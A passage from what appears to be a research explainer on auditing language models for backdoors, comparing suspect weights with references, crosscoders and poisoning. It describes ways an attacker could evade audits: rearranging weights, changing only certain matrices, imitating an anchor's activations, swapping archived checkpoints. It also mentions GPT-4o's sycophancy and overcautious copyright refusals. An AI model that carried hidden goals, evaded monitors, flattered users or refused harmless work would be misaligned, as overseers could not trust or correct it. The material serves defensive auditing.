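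This test somewhat favoured the attacker. Except for harmful compliance, the extra training pushed down the same words the study then used for scoring. A real attacker would have to guess which words an auditor might notice. Related words could also still rise to the top of the list without affecting the score.

The weight comparison did much worse on two other variants of the whale model. One had its weights rearranged in a way that leaves the function they compute exactly the same. In the other, the whole change was in matrices that the weight method doesn't compare. Even with the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st in one variant and 261st in the other. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both, and the activation methods did as well as before or better.

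No single method handled both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using at least one method that compares weights and one that compares activations or outputs. This makes sense because the two types of method fail for unrelated reasons. But the researchers didn't test a model with both kinds of evasion at once, so nobody knows how well the combination would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

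### Hidden from whom?

An auditor with an exact copy of the approved assistant would still catch any of these variants by comparing file hashes, because they hide what a weight change means but not that the weights have changed. The auditor may not be able to tell from the difference whether the change concerns whales or suppliers, but can reject the file without knowing.

When the reference is an ancestor, the auditor expects the weights to differ, so the two weight evasions are no longer equally easy to spot. Rearranged weights would still look strange. If two unrelated weight vectors of length 1 are roughly at right angles, they are about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ apart, so swapping them moves each one that far. Ordinary fine-tuning moves weights far less, as the training runs in *What Broke & Why* showed. An auditor who saw that nearly every vector in a matrix had moved that far would know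 that a normal update hadn't caused it. They could also try matching each unit with the one it most resembles in the base model, which might undo a simple rearrangement, though the study doesn't test this.

A change confined to certain matrices would attract much less attention, because many harmless LoRA fine-tunes also adapt only some of a model's matrices. An auditor could see which matrices had changed but would have no particular reason to worry.

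The extra training that hides a backdoor on ordinary text is even harder to spot this way, because it is just more fine-tuning, and the weight difference would look like any other until someone described it in words.

### When the control looks as suspicious as the backdoor

The control results cast doubt on some of the successes. The table shows the rank of the best refusal word for the harmful-compliance models and for their harmless controls.

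| Method | LoRA, backdoored | LoRA, control | Full, backdoored | Full, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 14 | 82 | 11 | 63 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| Diff Mining | 16,100 | 714 | 895 | 5 |

With LoRA, the best method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Both models had trained on many refusals, and the word shows that fine-tuning affected how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. If the two LoRA settings don't count as detections, the number of successes falls from 11 to nine.

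Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless full fine-tune and 895th for the dangerous one, so an auditor relying on these lists would have investigated the wrong model. Without the controls, the ranks for the backdoored models would not have revealed this error.

The result for the Musk control is more encouraging. The control was trained on the same questions about Musk as the backdoored model, and differed only in having neutral answers. The highest-ranked word of negative judgement in the J++-lens output was 3,143rd for the control and 20th for the backdoored model. This is good evidence that a weight comparison can detect a model's attitude to a subject and not just the subject, which an auditor of the hospital's assistant would need.

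The words would still be hard to interpret. The Musk targets include "broken", "poor" and "promises", none of which points to Musk. For the hospital's assistant, the equivalent words might be "reliable" and "recommended", which an auditor could read as merely a polite tone.

These controls can't expose every kind of false alarm. A model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce much the same list as the one with the whale backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that their methods show what fine-tuning changed, not whether the change is a backdoor.

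### Searching for the trigger

The study also tries to find what sets a behaviour off. This search looks at the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it. When training adjusts such a matrix, the adjustment is a sum of terms

$$\sum_p g_p\, h_p^\top$$

where $h_p$ is an activation that the matrix read at position $p$ of the training data, and $g_p$ is the error signal there. The input side of the change therefore consists of activations from the training data, with the most weight on those that mattered most for getting the answer right. In a backdoored model the trigger decides the answer, so its activation should be prominent.

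To use this, Petrowitsch and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary into a short message, ran the suspect model on it, and measured how closely the token's activation aligned with the strongest right singular vectors in the first eight layers. They compared this with several other searches, including a behavioural sweep, which adds each token to three harmless prompts and measures how much the first token of the suspect's answer changes relative to the base model's. The table gives the trigger's rank.

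| Backdoor | Weight search, backdoored | Weight search, control | Sweep, backdoored | Sweep, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 811 | 106 | 10,202 | 9,714 |
| Whales | 112 | 150 | 11,150 | 14,272 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1,196 | 18,336 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 19,424 |
| Music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 | 2,506 |
| Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 | 69,562 |

On the last four backdoors, the weight search ranked the triggers very high, but it ranked the controls' "triggers" just as high, even though the controls have no hidden behaviour to set off. The search finds whatever fine-tuning trained the model to attend to. For the Musk model, the first ten candidates also included "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett", presumably because the training data had questions about other public figures too.

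On the fixed-reply and whale models, the search ranked "hate" and "whale" first. Training included the answers as well as the prompts, and those words appeared in every triggered answer. This could still help an auditor, since it reveals the behaviour instead of the trigger.

The sweep had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It clearly separated a backdoored model from its control on harmful compliance with full fine-tuning, because it tests whether a word changes the answer. It failed on most of the other backdoors. This is unsurprising for the two whale behaviours, since the sweep checks the first token and the whales appear only after the first sentence.

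An auditor could combine the two searches by taking the top candidates from the weight search, adding each one to harmless prompts, and reading the whole answers from both models. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend a check like this but don't report how well it would work. In the hospital's case, the candidates would probably include many billing terms and perhaps "wheelchair", and the auditor would have to notice that only the answers to prompts with "wheelchair" kept mentioning the same supplier.

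### How much of the training data was poisoned

These results all come from one small model and from backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained themselves. Larger models, or backdoors inserted in other ways, may behave differently.

The share of poisoned data in this study is a more serious limitation for covert goal edits. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples demonstrated the hidden behaviour. In a real attack, such examples might be a tiny part of a large, legitimate update, and the hidden behaviour could then rank below the directions that the auditor examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't tested smaller shares.

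Results for the Musk model suggest that the problem can begin well before the share becomes tiny, since a fifth of its training examples were about Musk. When the logit lens was applied to only the strongest direction in each layer, the best rank for a word of negative judgement was 1,461. It was 468 with two directions, 241 with four, and 31 with eight. Much of the attitude was evidently in the weaker directions, even though nothing as large as a billing system was competing with it. The J++-lens needed fewer directions, with ranks of 63 for one and 20 for eight, but it can only translate the directions it is given.

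## Comparing models from different developers

To interpret a weight difference, an auditor needs the earlier model that the suspect came from. The hospital may not be able to get it, or the auditor may worry that it already favoured the supplier. The auditor can instead compare the suspect with another developer's model, such as a rival assistant. That model is unlikely to favour the supplier, but it will also differ from the suspect in almost every other way.

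### Why subtraction doesn't work

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers per token in its residual stream, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096, so an auditor can't subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both have 4,096, so an auditor could subtract their activations, but the result would be meaningless.

Suppose one model represents invoices by the direction $(1, 0)$ and another by $(0, 1)$. Both can handle invoices equally well, because training fits each model's later layers to the direction that model uses. Subtracting the second direction from the first gives $(1, -1)$, a large difference even though both directions represent the same concept. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model mostly avoids this problem, because the fine-tuned model inherits its directions from the base model.

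A crosscoder can handle separately built models because a latent's directions in the two models can be completely unrelated. But it needs matching activations from both models, and the models may split the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend the shorter piece until the two texts match, then pair the activations at the last token of each. This method aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models they studied.

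Even models with the same training data can look quite different. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and the other was an ordinary transformer. Using their best crosscoder, they classed 4,136 of 23,076 latents (18%) as specific to one model. Their rule was lenient, since a latent could count as specific to one model even if its direction in the other was 60% as long as in the first. Still, an auditor comparing two developers' models should expect many differences unrelated to tampering.

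Chaudhari and colleagues also found that a standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though each latent's directions in the two models were almost at right angles. They take this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. That doesn't follow, because separately trained models can store the same concept along unrelated directions, as in the invoice example.

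### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

A standard crosscoder tends to favour shared latents, because each one reduces reconstruction error for both models. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves latents for concepts that only one model has. Before training, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary into a shared set $I_S$ and two exclusive sets, $I_A$ for model A and $I_B$ for model B. In their main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 90% in the shared set and 5% in each exclusive set.

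The encoder for a latent in $I_A$ reads only model A's activations. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model from its own set and the shared one:

$$\hat a^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat a^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

These formulas omit the constant terms. The direction $d_i^B$ stays at exactly zero throughout training for every latent in $I_A$, as does $d_i^A$ for every latent in $I_B$.

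This changes which concepts are included. Model B's error has no influence in $I_A$, so a shared concept has no advantage there over an exclusive one.

Equal terms also let shared concepts into the exclusive sets. The DFC can put one latent for "invoices" in $I_A$ and another in $I_B$. The relative decoder norm of every exclusive latent is exactly 0 or 1 because the other model's direction is zero by design, so the auditor can't use it to judge whether the other model lacks the concept. The auditor also mostly chooses the number of exclusive latents. An extra term in the loss even pushes unused latents to become active again, so two identical models might well yield thousands of "exclusive" latents.

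A comparison between models with no real difference would show how serious this is. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, uses such a check and counts a crosscoder as reliable only if it has at least twice as many specific latents as a null comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no such check for the DFC. The number of exclusive latents in a DFC is set in advance, so the auditor would have to compare their quality instead.

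### Tests against a standard crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on synthetic activations, where they knew which concepts each model had. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions. About 51 concepts belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. To imitate separate training, they scrambled model B's directions with a random transformation. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's latents had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true direction.

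Across five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case in real models. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it placed in an exclusive set, and others matched no concept.

The DFC also beat a crosscoder with designated shared latents, the variant that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced, but the test favored the DFC. That variant forces each designated latent to have the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tune but not after somebody has scrambled one model's directions.

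Nobody has a list of the true differences between real models, so the researchers created an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means the effect did not carry over at all.

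On Llama and Qwen, the DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. If anything, the comparison favored the standard crosscoder, because it used that crosscoder's 500 most lopsided latents for each model but a random sample from the DFC. The two crosscoders had the same general quality. Both explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, and for both, the judge was correct about 88% of the time when matching descriptions of latents to texts.

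A score of 5 is weaker evidence than it appears, though. One Llama latent with this score made Llama talk about floating islands, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen presumably has a concept of islands, so the translation may have failed. Other latents with the top score concerned hiking trails, winter storms, leap years and the web framework Django, and it's unlikely that either model lacks a concept of winter storms.

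Jiralerspong and Bricken say that an exclusive latent shows that two models represent a concept differently, not that one of them lacks it. Qwen has a distinct direction for the concept, while Llama has no direct linear equivalent.

### Llama and Qwen

The researchers trained the DFC for the first comparison on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Half the text came from the web and half from chat conversations.

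One of the latents exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely the model's answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. When the researchers suppressed the latent, Qwen discussed the events more openly, and when they amplified the latent, Qwen defended the government's actions. Across 30 questions on sensitive subjects, amplification made the answers more pro-government and suppression made them less so, while the text stayed coherent. Amplifying the latent also made Qwen bring up the Communist Party when asked about other countries' controversies.

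The automatic label for this latent mentioned human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. It described a subject, and only steering revealed that the latent controlled an attitude. A latent for the hospital's favoured supplier might similarly be labelled "mobility equipment".

Narrower latents in Qwen's set concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Amplifying each one made Qwen produce pro-government statements in reply to "What's on your mind?". Suppressing them had no interpretable effect.

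In Llama's set, the researchers found a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority. When it was amplified strongly, Llama answered a request to describe Italy by praising the United States. Anthropic reports that suppressing the latent had no notable effect. Amplifying it can therefore produce the attitude, but there is no evidence that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it. The evidence is much stronger for the Chinese latent, because both amplifying and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

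Jiralerspong and Bricken then checked whether other training runs found the same things. They had five DFC runs for this pair: three with 5% exclusive sets and different random seeds, one with 3%, and one with 1%. They also had one standard crosscoder.

| Subject of the latent | DFC runs that found it | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 5 of 5 | found |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 | missed |
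| Chinese lending | 3 of 5 | missed |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 5 | missed |
| Taiwan | 2 of 5 | missed |
| South China Sea | 1 of 5 | missed |

The standard crosscoder's latent for party alignment ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor checking latents in that order might never have reached it.

The counts depend on judging differently labelled latents to be the same. One run's "party alignment" latent covered authoritarian governments in general, including Russia, Cuba and Ethiopia. In the 3% run, the match for American exceptionalism was a latent for strong claims and persuasive language about American politics. The steering tests used latents from one 5% run, so they don't show that each of these counterparts has the same effect.

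### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The second comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. One latent exclusive to GPT-OSS controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-OSS normally declines to write out song lyrics. Suppressing the latent made it try, but it mostly invented the lyrics instead of reproducing memorised ones, and the text quickly became less coherent. Amplifying the latent made GPT-OSS refuse harmless requests on copyright grounds, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe.

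Another GPT-OSS latent made the model call itself ChatGPT, but only at strengths where its writing had already begun to break down.

The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find a difference nobody was looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected political differences from earlier research, but they had not known about this one. However, the behavior was already visible in the reasoning GPT-OSS writes before it answers. Without any steering, the model wrote there that the lyrics were copyrighted and that it must refuse. The researchers report no repeat runs for this pair of models, so nobody knows how reliably the DFC would find the copyright latent again.

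DeepSeek's side also had a latent for party alignment. Suppressing it reduced censorship and amplifying it produced propaganda, much as in Qwen. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours across models. But DeepSeek made this model by further training a Qwen3-8B base model, so the two results are not independent.

The shared ancestry also shows why an auditor might want a reference model from a separate developer. If the political slant was already in the Qwen base model, comparing DeepSeek's model with that base might not have revealed it. GPT-OSS does not share that ancestry, so the comparison with it still revealed the slant.

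### From thousands of latents to eight

Very few of the exclusive latents corresponded to a demonstrated difference in behaviour. The researchers kept latents that were active and had understandable descriptions, then asked Claude to flag any that might matter for safety. They tested promising ones by steering.

| Stage | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the exclusive set (approximate) | 6,550 | 6,550 | 6,550 | 6,550 |
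| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Highlighted for clear steering effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

That is eight of the 1,063 flagged latents. Most of the flagged latents concerned subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many appeared in both models, as separate "exclusive" latents for what looked like the same concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge these are probably false alarms, since both models refused similar requests. They suggest the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

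They respond to the problem of numbers by treating the DFC as a screening tool. In an audit, missing a dangerous latent is worse than checking a harmless one, so they accept false alarms in return for high recall, which means the tool should miss few dangerous latents. Steering and other tests can then remove the false alarms.

This is a reasonable way to use the method, but there is little evidence that its recall is high. Recall has been measured directly only on the synthetic activations. On real models, the narrower latents appeared in some runs but not others, and an auditor of the hospital's assistant needs the narrow ones. Running the DFC several times would help. If a single run has a one-in-three chance of finding a latent, eight runs give about a 96% chance of finding it at least once, because $1 - (2/3)^8 \approx 0.96$. Each run took about a day on one graphics card, which is practical,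 but eight runs would also produce eight lists of several thousand latents. The estimate also excludes any latents that every run missed.

The filtering could also throw out a latent that the DFC had found. Claude was instructed to check whether a latent related to harmful content such as prejudice, censorship, deception or violence, so it would probably discard a latent for a wheelchair supplier as harmless. An auditor could instead instruct it to keep every latent related to a company, but would have to suspect commercial favouritism first.

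Confirming a latent doesn't show where it came from. The copyright refusals look like OpenAI's deliberate policy. Qwen's political answers could come from a decision by Alibaba, from Qwen's training data, or from both. Llama's patriotic direction may simply reflect the amount of American writing on the web. Nobody planted any of these behaviours for the test, so the comparisons don't show whether the DFC would find a covert goal edit. If it did find a preference for one supplier in the hospital's assistant, the auditor still couldn't tell whether the cause was sabotage, a developer's choice or an accident of the training data. Comparing the assistant with its previous version would at least show whether the preference arrived with the billing update.

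### Would it have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy?

In March 2026, Anthropic suggested that comparing successive versions might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April 2025 update went out, but nobody tested this. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights, and Anthropic had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models when it made the suggestion.

It could work, because sycophancy affects ordinary conversations and so should leave traces in general chat data, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. Some evidence also suggests that the DFC can handle successive versions. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Amplifying one latent exclusive to the newer model raised the share of prompts on which it chose a correct tool by 65 percentage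 points. A standard crosscoder needed 33 latents for its best result, a gain of 70 points.

That experiment was easier than the GPT-4o case. Tool use was the main thing the newer model had learned, half the crosscoder's training text was tool-use examples, and the researchers ranked latents by how much more active they were on those examples. OpenAI would have had to find sycophancy among all the other changes in an update without knowing to look for it.

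The shared latents also held part of the change. Amplifying 38 of them raised correct tool choice by 62.5 points, nearly as much as amplifying the single exclusive latent. When Shportko and colleagues penalised activity in the exclusive latents, more of the tool-use signal seemed to move into the shared set. They conclude that the exclusive set concentrates the strongest differences but doesn't contain all of them.

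This matters for sycophancy because models generally have the concept already, as Jiralerspong and Bricken's results show. To test whether their dictionary could translate between models, they took a sycophancy direction from Llama, rebuilt it in Qwen from ten shared latents, and made Qwen sycophantic too. The older GPT-4o could presumably also flatter its users, and the update may mainly have made it do so more often. A DFC would then classify sycophancy as a shared concept, so an auditor reading the exclusive lists would not see it. Ranking latents by how much more active they had become, as OpenAI did in its work on emergent misalignment, seems better suited to finding such a change.

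Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that the DFC performed poorly in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tunes. It produced "mirror features", pairs of apparently matching latents with one on each model's exclusive side. Two versions of GPT-4o would be at least as similar as a base model and its fine-tune, so the same problem could well arise. OpenAI could find out whether it does, since it is probably the only organisation with both sets of weights and it already knows what the comparison should show.

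## When the reference may be compromised or does not exist

A comparison can only reveal what entered the suspect after somebody saved the reference. Suppose a hidden goal adds $g$ to a model's weights, and it was already there when the developer saved the reference. The auditor then computes

$$(\theta_S + g) - (\theta_R + g) = \theta_S - \theta_R$$

which is the result two clean models would have given. (In reality, later training would also change $g$ a little.) If the auditor finds nothing suspicious, the suspect may have no hidden goal, or it may have one that is older than the reference. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know who vouches for the reference, and from what date.

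### Why an early checkpoint may not be clean

An auditor who distrusts last year's assistant could instead use as the reference the base model from before the developer's staff fine-tuned it. But base models learn largely from text on the public web, where anyone can publish, so the base model could be compromised too.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

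The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones probably need more documents, though Souly and colleagues leave that question open. In Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty experiment, a backdoor with a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples to install, while the loyalty was much slower to install. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make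 the hospital's assistant favour a supplier. It does show that an auditor can't assume a base model is clean just because it is early or because an attacker could have written only a tiny share of its training data.

### Dating a change

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training. If an auditor already suspects a particular behaviour, such as recommending one supplier too often, they can run the same test on older and older checkpoints until the behaviour disappears. If the behaviour persists once it appears, the auditor can instead start with the middle checkpoint and rule out half of the remaining checkpoints with each test, so 1,000 checkpoints take about ten tests. If the preference is absent on 3 March and present on 10 March, the auditor can examine the data used for training that week and check who was able to change it.

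An auditor with no particular suspicion can compare neighbouring checkpoints. The whole difference is the sum of the steps:

$$\theta_n - \theta_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

Splitting the comparison into weekly steps makes a single manual edit to the weights easier to find, because the edit is mixed with a week of authorised training instead of a year of it. Splitting helps much less if a saboteur scattered poisoned examples through the whole dataset, because every step then contains a small part of the change.

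A behavioural test can also date the poisoning too late. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor began to work only after the model had been trained on enough poisoned documents, so the first of them arrived earlier than such a test would suggest. Measuring activations may give an earlier date. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tracked a backdoor as they trained it into a model. Their measure flagged a subject related to the trigger within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still often misfired.

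Sometimes every saved checkpoint will have the behaviour. The only version certain to lack it is the untrained model, whose weights are random numbers. That version is useless as a reference because its difference from the current model includes everything the model has learned.

### Who keeps the old copies

Someone who can alter the current model may also be able to alter the archive. Suppose a saboteur edits the hospital's assistant in March and then replaces February's checkpoint with a copy that has the same edit. Comparing the two files would not reveal the edit, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that nobody changed the assistant in March.

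To prevent this, the developer could deposit either a hash of the February model or its full weights with an independent party. A hash is easy to store and reveals nothing about the model, and a signed list of file hashes like the one Maruseac and colleagues describe would be enough. The replaced checkpoint would no longer match it, so the auditor would know that somebody had tampered with the archive, but would still have no original to compare with the suspect. Depositing the full weights would make the comparison possible, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal them from.

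A deposit establishes what the model was on a certain day, but not that it was free of hidden goals. If poisoned web pages had already given the base model a hidden goal, the deposited copy would have that goal too. Regular deposits would be more useful than a single one. With monthly deposits, an auditor could date a change to within a month without relying on the developer's archive. If the developer also deposited hashes of the training data in the order it was used in training, the auditor could check that the data they were shown for that month was the data the model was trained on.

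### Comparing suspects with each other

An auditor with no trusted copy might have several suspect models, for example assistants that one developer supplied to different hospitals. If two of them treat a supplier differently, at least one has learned something that the other hasn't, but the comparison doesn't show which one was tampered with. If they treat the supplier identically, both may be clean or both may have the same edit.

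Suspect models from the same source may well have similar edits. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an unverified account by zxsimon, describes a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street. The organisers had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. When each copy was compared with the original, the three sets of weight changes were highly correlated. Without the original, subtracting one suspect model from another would have cancelled out much of the change.

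The suspect models were more useful as controls for one another. The participants guessed a different hidden output for each model and used an automated search to find prompts that produced it. The search did much worse when they tried to get one model's guessed output from another model, and it found no prompts that reliably worked on the original DeepSeek-V3. This is evidence that each output was specific to its model, although zxsimon is not sure that the team found the real backdoors. Even with the original for comparison, the participants struggled to decide what counted as anomalous. When they amplified the weight changes, the models wrote encyclopaedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German, which could have been part of the backdoors or a side effect of the amplification.

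### Two references with a common source

A model from another developer is a better reference if that developer could not have made the same edit. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder can compare the two models. Two such references are safer than one, but how much safer depends on what they have in common.

Suppose the suspect has a hidden edit, and each of two references has a 1% chance of carrying the same edit. The edit cancels out of both comparisons only if both references carry it. If the two chances are independent, the probability of this is

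$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that both developers trained on the same public dataset, and there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker poisoned it. Each reference also has a separate risk $r$ from its developer's own data and staff. To keep each reference's total risk at 1%, $r$ must satisfy

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)(1 - r) = 0.01$$

which gives $r \approx 0.005$. The probability that both references carry the edit is then

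$$0.005 + 0.995\, r^2 \approx 0.005$$

or one in 200. Each reference is exactly as trustworthy as before, but the pair is 50 times as likely to fail. If all the risk came from the shared dataset, the probability would be 1%, and the second reference would add nothing.

The problem is worse if the suspect also trained on that dataset and faces the same risks. If the suspect has the edit, there is about a 50% chance that it came from the shared data, in which case both references have it too. Comparing the suspect with both references would then miss about half of the edits, even though each reference looked 99% safe.

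Developers share sources. Many train on Wikipedia, and Souly and colleagues cite an argument that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens. Companies also build on each other's models, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. So an auditor who uses another company's model as the reference still needs to find out which datasets and base models it shares with the suspect.

### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

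Haselhorst and colleagues make a reference for each suspect. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \sum_\ell \left\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x) - h_\ell^{S}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

The auditor measures the residual streams of the anchor and the suspect at the last token of the prompt $x$. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the anchor can't learn it from them. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and looks for subjects on which they still differ.

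In principle, this removes the authorised change from the difference between the two models. If the 10,000 prompts include many billing questions, the anchor learns to handle billing as the suspect does, and only the other differences remain.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, with a score six standard deviations above the average. An auditor could therefore have found the right subject without knowing the trigger.

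This result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also found less in models that nobody had tampered with for a test. It gave a moderate signal for political censorship in a Qwen model, but no relevant group reached the top ten for a DeepSeek model. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since no other subject resembles one.

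They also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That is too optimistic, because 48% would satisfy many attackers. A saboteur would probably be content with an assistant that favoured the supplier in half of all purchases, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st.

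Ordinary prompts are hard to choose in the hospital's case. Staff discuss purchases every day, so if the auditor used the hospital's own traffic, the anchor would learn the preference and the difference would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find behaviour that common prompts trigger. Public chat logs rarely mention wheelchair tenders or procedure codes, so if the auditor used those instead, the model's billing behaviour would stand out along with its supplier preference. An auditor would do better to write billing questions that don't involve purchasing, but this requires some idea of where the hidden behaviour might be.

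The anchor also has to be clean. If it already favours the supplier, that preference can cancel out in the comparison, as with any other compromised reference. Using an anchor shifts the auditor's trust from the developer's old checkpoints to whoever made the anchor.

### Retraining from vetted data

The developer could also make a new reference by repeating the billing update, starting from last year's assistant and using only examples that somebody has checked. This would approximate $\theta_A$, the assistant that the approved data alone would have produced. The auditor should have the developer train at least two such copies with different random seeds, because even clean runs give different weights. A difference between the suspect and both copies then matters only if it is unlike the difference between the copies.

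The new reference can inherit hidden goals from the model it was retrained from. If last year's assistant already had the preference, the retrained one probably will too. Repeating the pretraining as well would remove that doubt, but few developers could afford to do that just to make a reference.

Vetting for this purpose doesn't have to be very precise. The developer can throw out anything doubtful, because losing a harmless example does little harm. Souly and colleagues' results also suggest that a filter can miss some of the poison and still work. If an attacker planted 250 documents and the filter removed 60%, 100 would remain, which was too few in their pretraining experiments. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 1,000, which would leave 400.

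Recognising the poisoned data is harder. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate conversations from their training data, and it picked out poisoned ones, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. Those poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence. But a conversation that recommends a particular wheelchair looks like good advice, so a reviewer would have to notice that hundreds of conversations recommend the same brand.

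### Cleaning the suspect

Another option is to train the suspect model further on clean data to try to erase any hidden behaviour. The hospital could then use the cleaned copy instead of the suspect model, or an auditor could compare the two to find what the cleaning removed. The comparison would miss any hidden behaviour that survived the cleaning, because both models would have it.

Some backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored model on an unrelated task, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an owner who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

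The figure of 40% comes from one backdoor and one task, and other combinations gave different results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left some wholly or partly in place, and "rerouted" others. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor worked almost perfectly in every version at the start, but how fast it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the training data.

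An auditor therefore can't be certain that any given amount of clean training is enough. The only direct way to check is to test whether the hidden behaviour is gone, and an auditor who could run that test would not have needed the cleaned copy to find the behaviour.

### Microsoft's scanner

All these substitutes fail if the suspect and the reference share the hidden behaviour. A scanner that examines only the suspect doesn't have this weakness. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Microsoft that needs the model's files but no reference, further training or knowledge of what triggers the behaviour.

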